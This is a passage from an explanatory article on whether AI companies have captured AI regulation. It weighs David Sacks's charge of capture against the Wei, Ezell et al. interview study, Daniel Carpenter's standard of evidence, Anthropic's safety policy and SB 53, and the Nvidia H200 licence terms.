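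Kahn makes a similar point about Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Big restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than small ones, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is loose, because training a leading model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Sacks had a better argument when he warned that a regulator would create long queues for approval. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. OpenAI held back new models in 2026 while officials finished their testing rules. That delay supports Sacks's argument, regardless of any motive he has as a venture capitalist.

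### What it would take to show capture

Sacks uses "regulatory capture" to mean a leading company seeking strict rules that keep rivals out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it more broadly, as a policy that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about through some identifiable kind of influence. Under this definition, a good law isn't capture even if companies lobbied for it. Weak rules, or none, can count as capture just as strict ones can.

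One study listed 15 kinds of influence and included 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with experts in government, universities and civil society. Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine.

Most of the experts didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. Their main fear, the reverse of Sacks's, was that companies would get rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A former congressional staffer gave an explanation that fits Anthropic better: large companies may want the law to require what they already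 do, so that competitors have to match them while their own costs stay the same. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, two years before SB 53 required large developers to publish theirs.

Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some companies' accusations of regulatory capture. Their examples included statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's head of AI research and the head of Hugging Face, all supporters of open models. They added that many companies that back regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

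The study is a limited test for the later fights because it predates them and the researchers deliberately excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Their definition of capture also requires agreement on the public interest, but their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who mainly wants faster innovation and someone who mainly wants to prevent harm could agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it was captured. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations made during a debate can be premature. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are less cautious and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

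A rule that matches a company's wishes isn't enough to show capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued. Tran and colleagues cite his point alongside a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often respond to a comment to explain why they are rejecting it.

By this standard, Anthropic's leaked draft bill doesn't count as capture yet because it isn't law. The H200 licence terms come closer, since Nvidia's Chinese customers reportedly sent back edits to Commerce's draft. To show capture, investigators would need to compare that draft with the final terms, trace any change to those edits, and persuade people who disagree about exports that the change made the country worse off.
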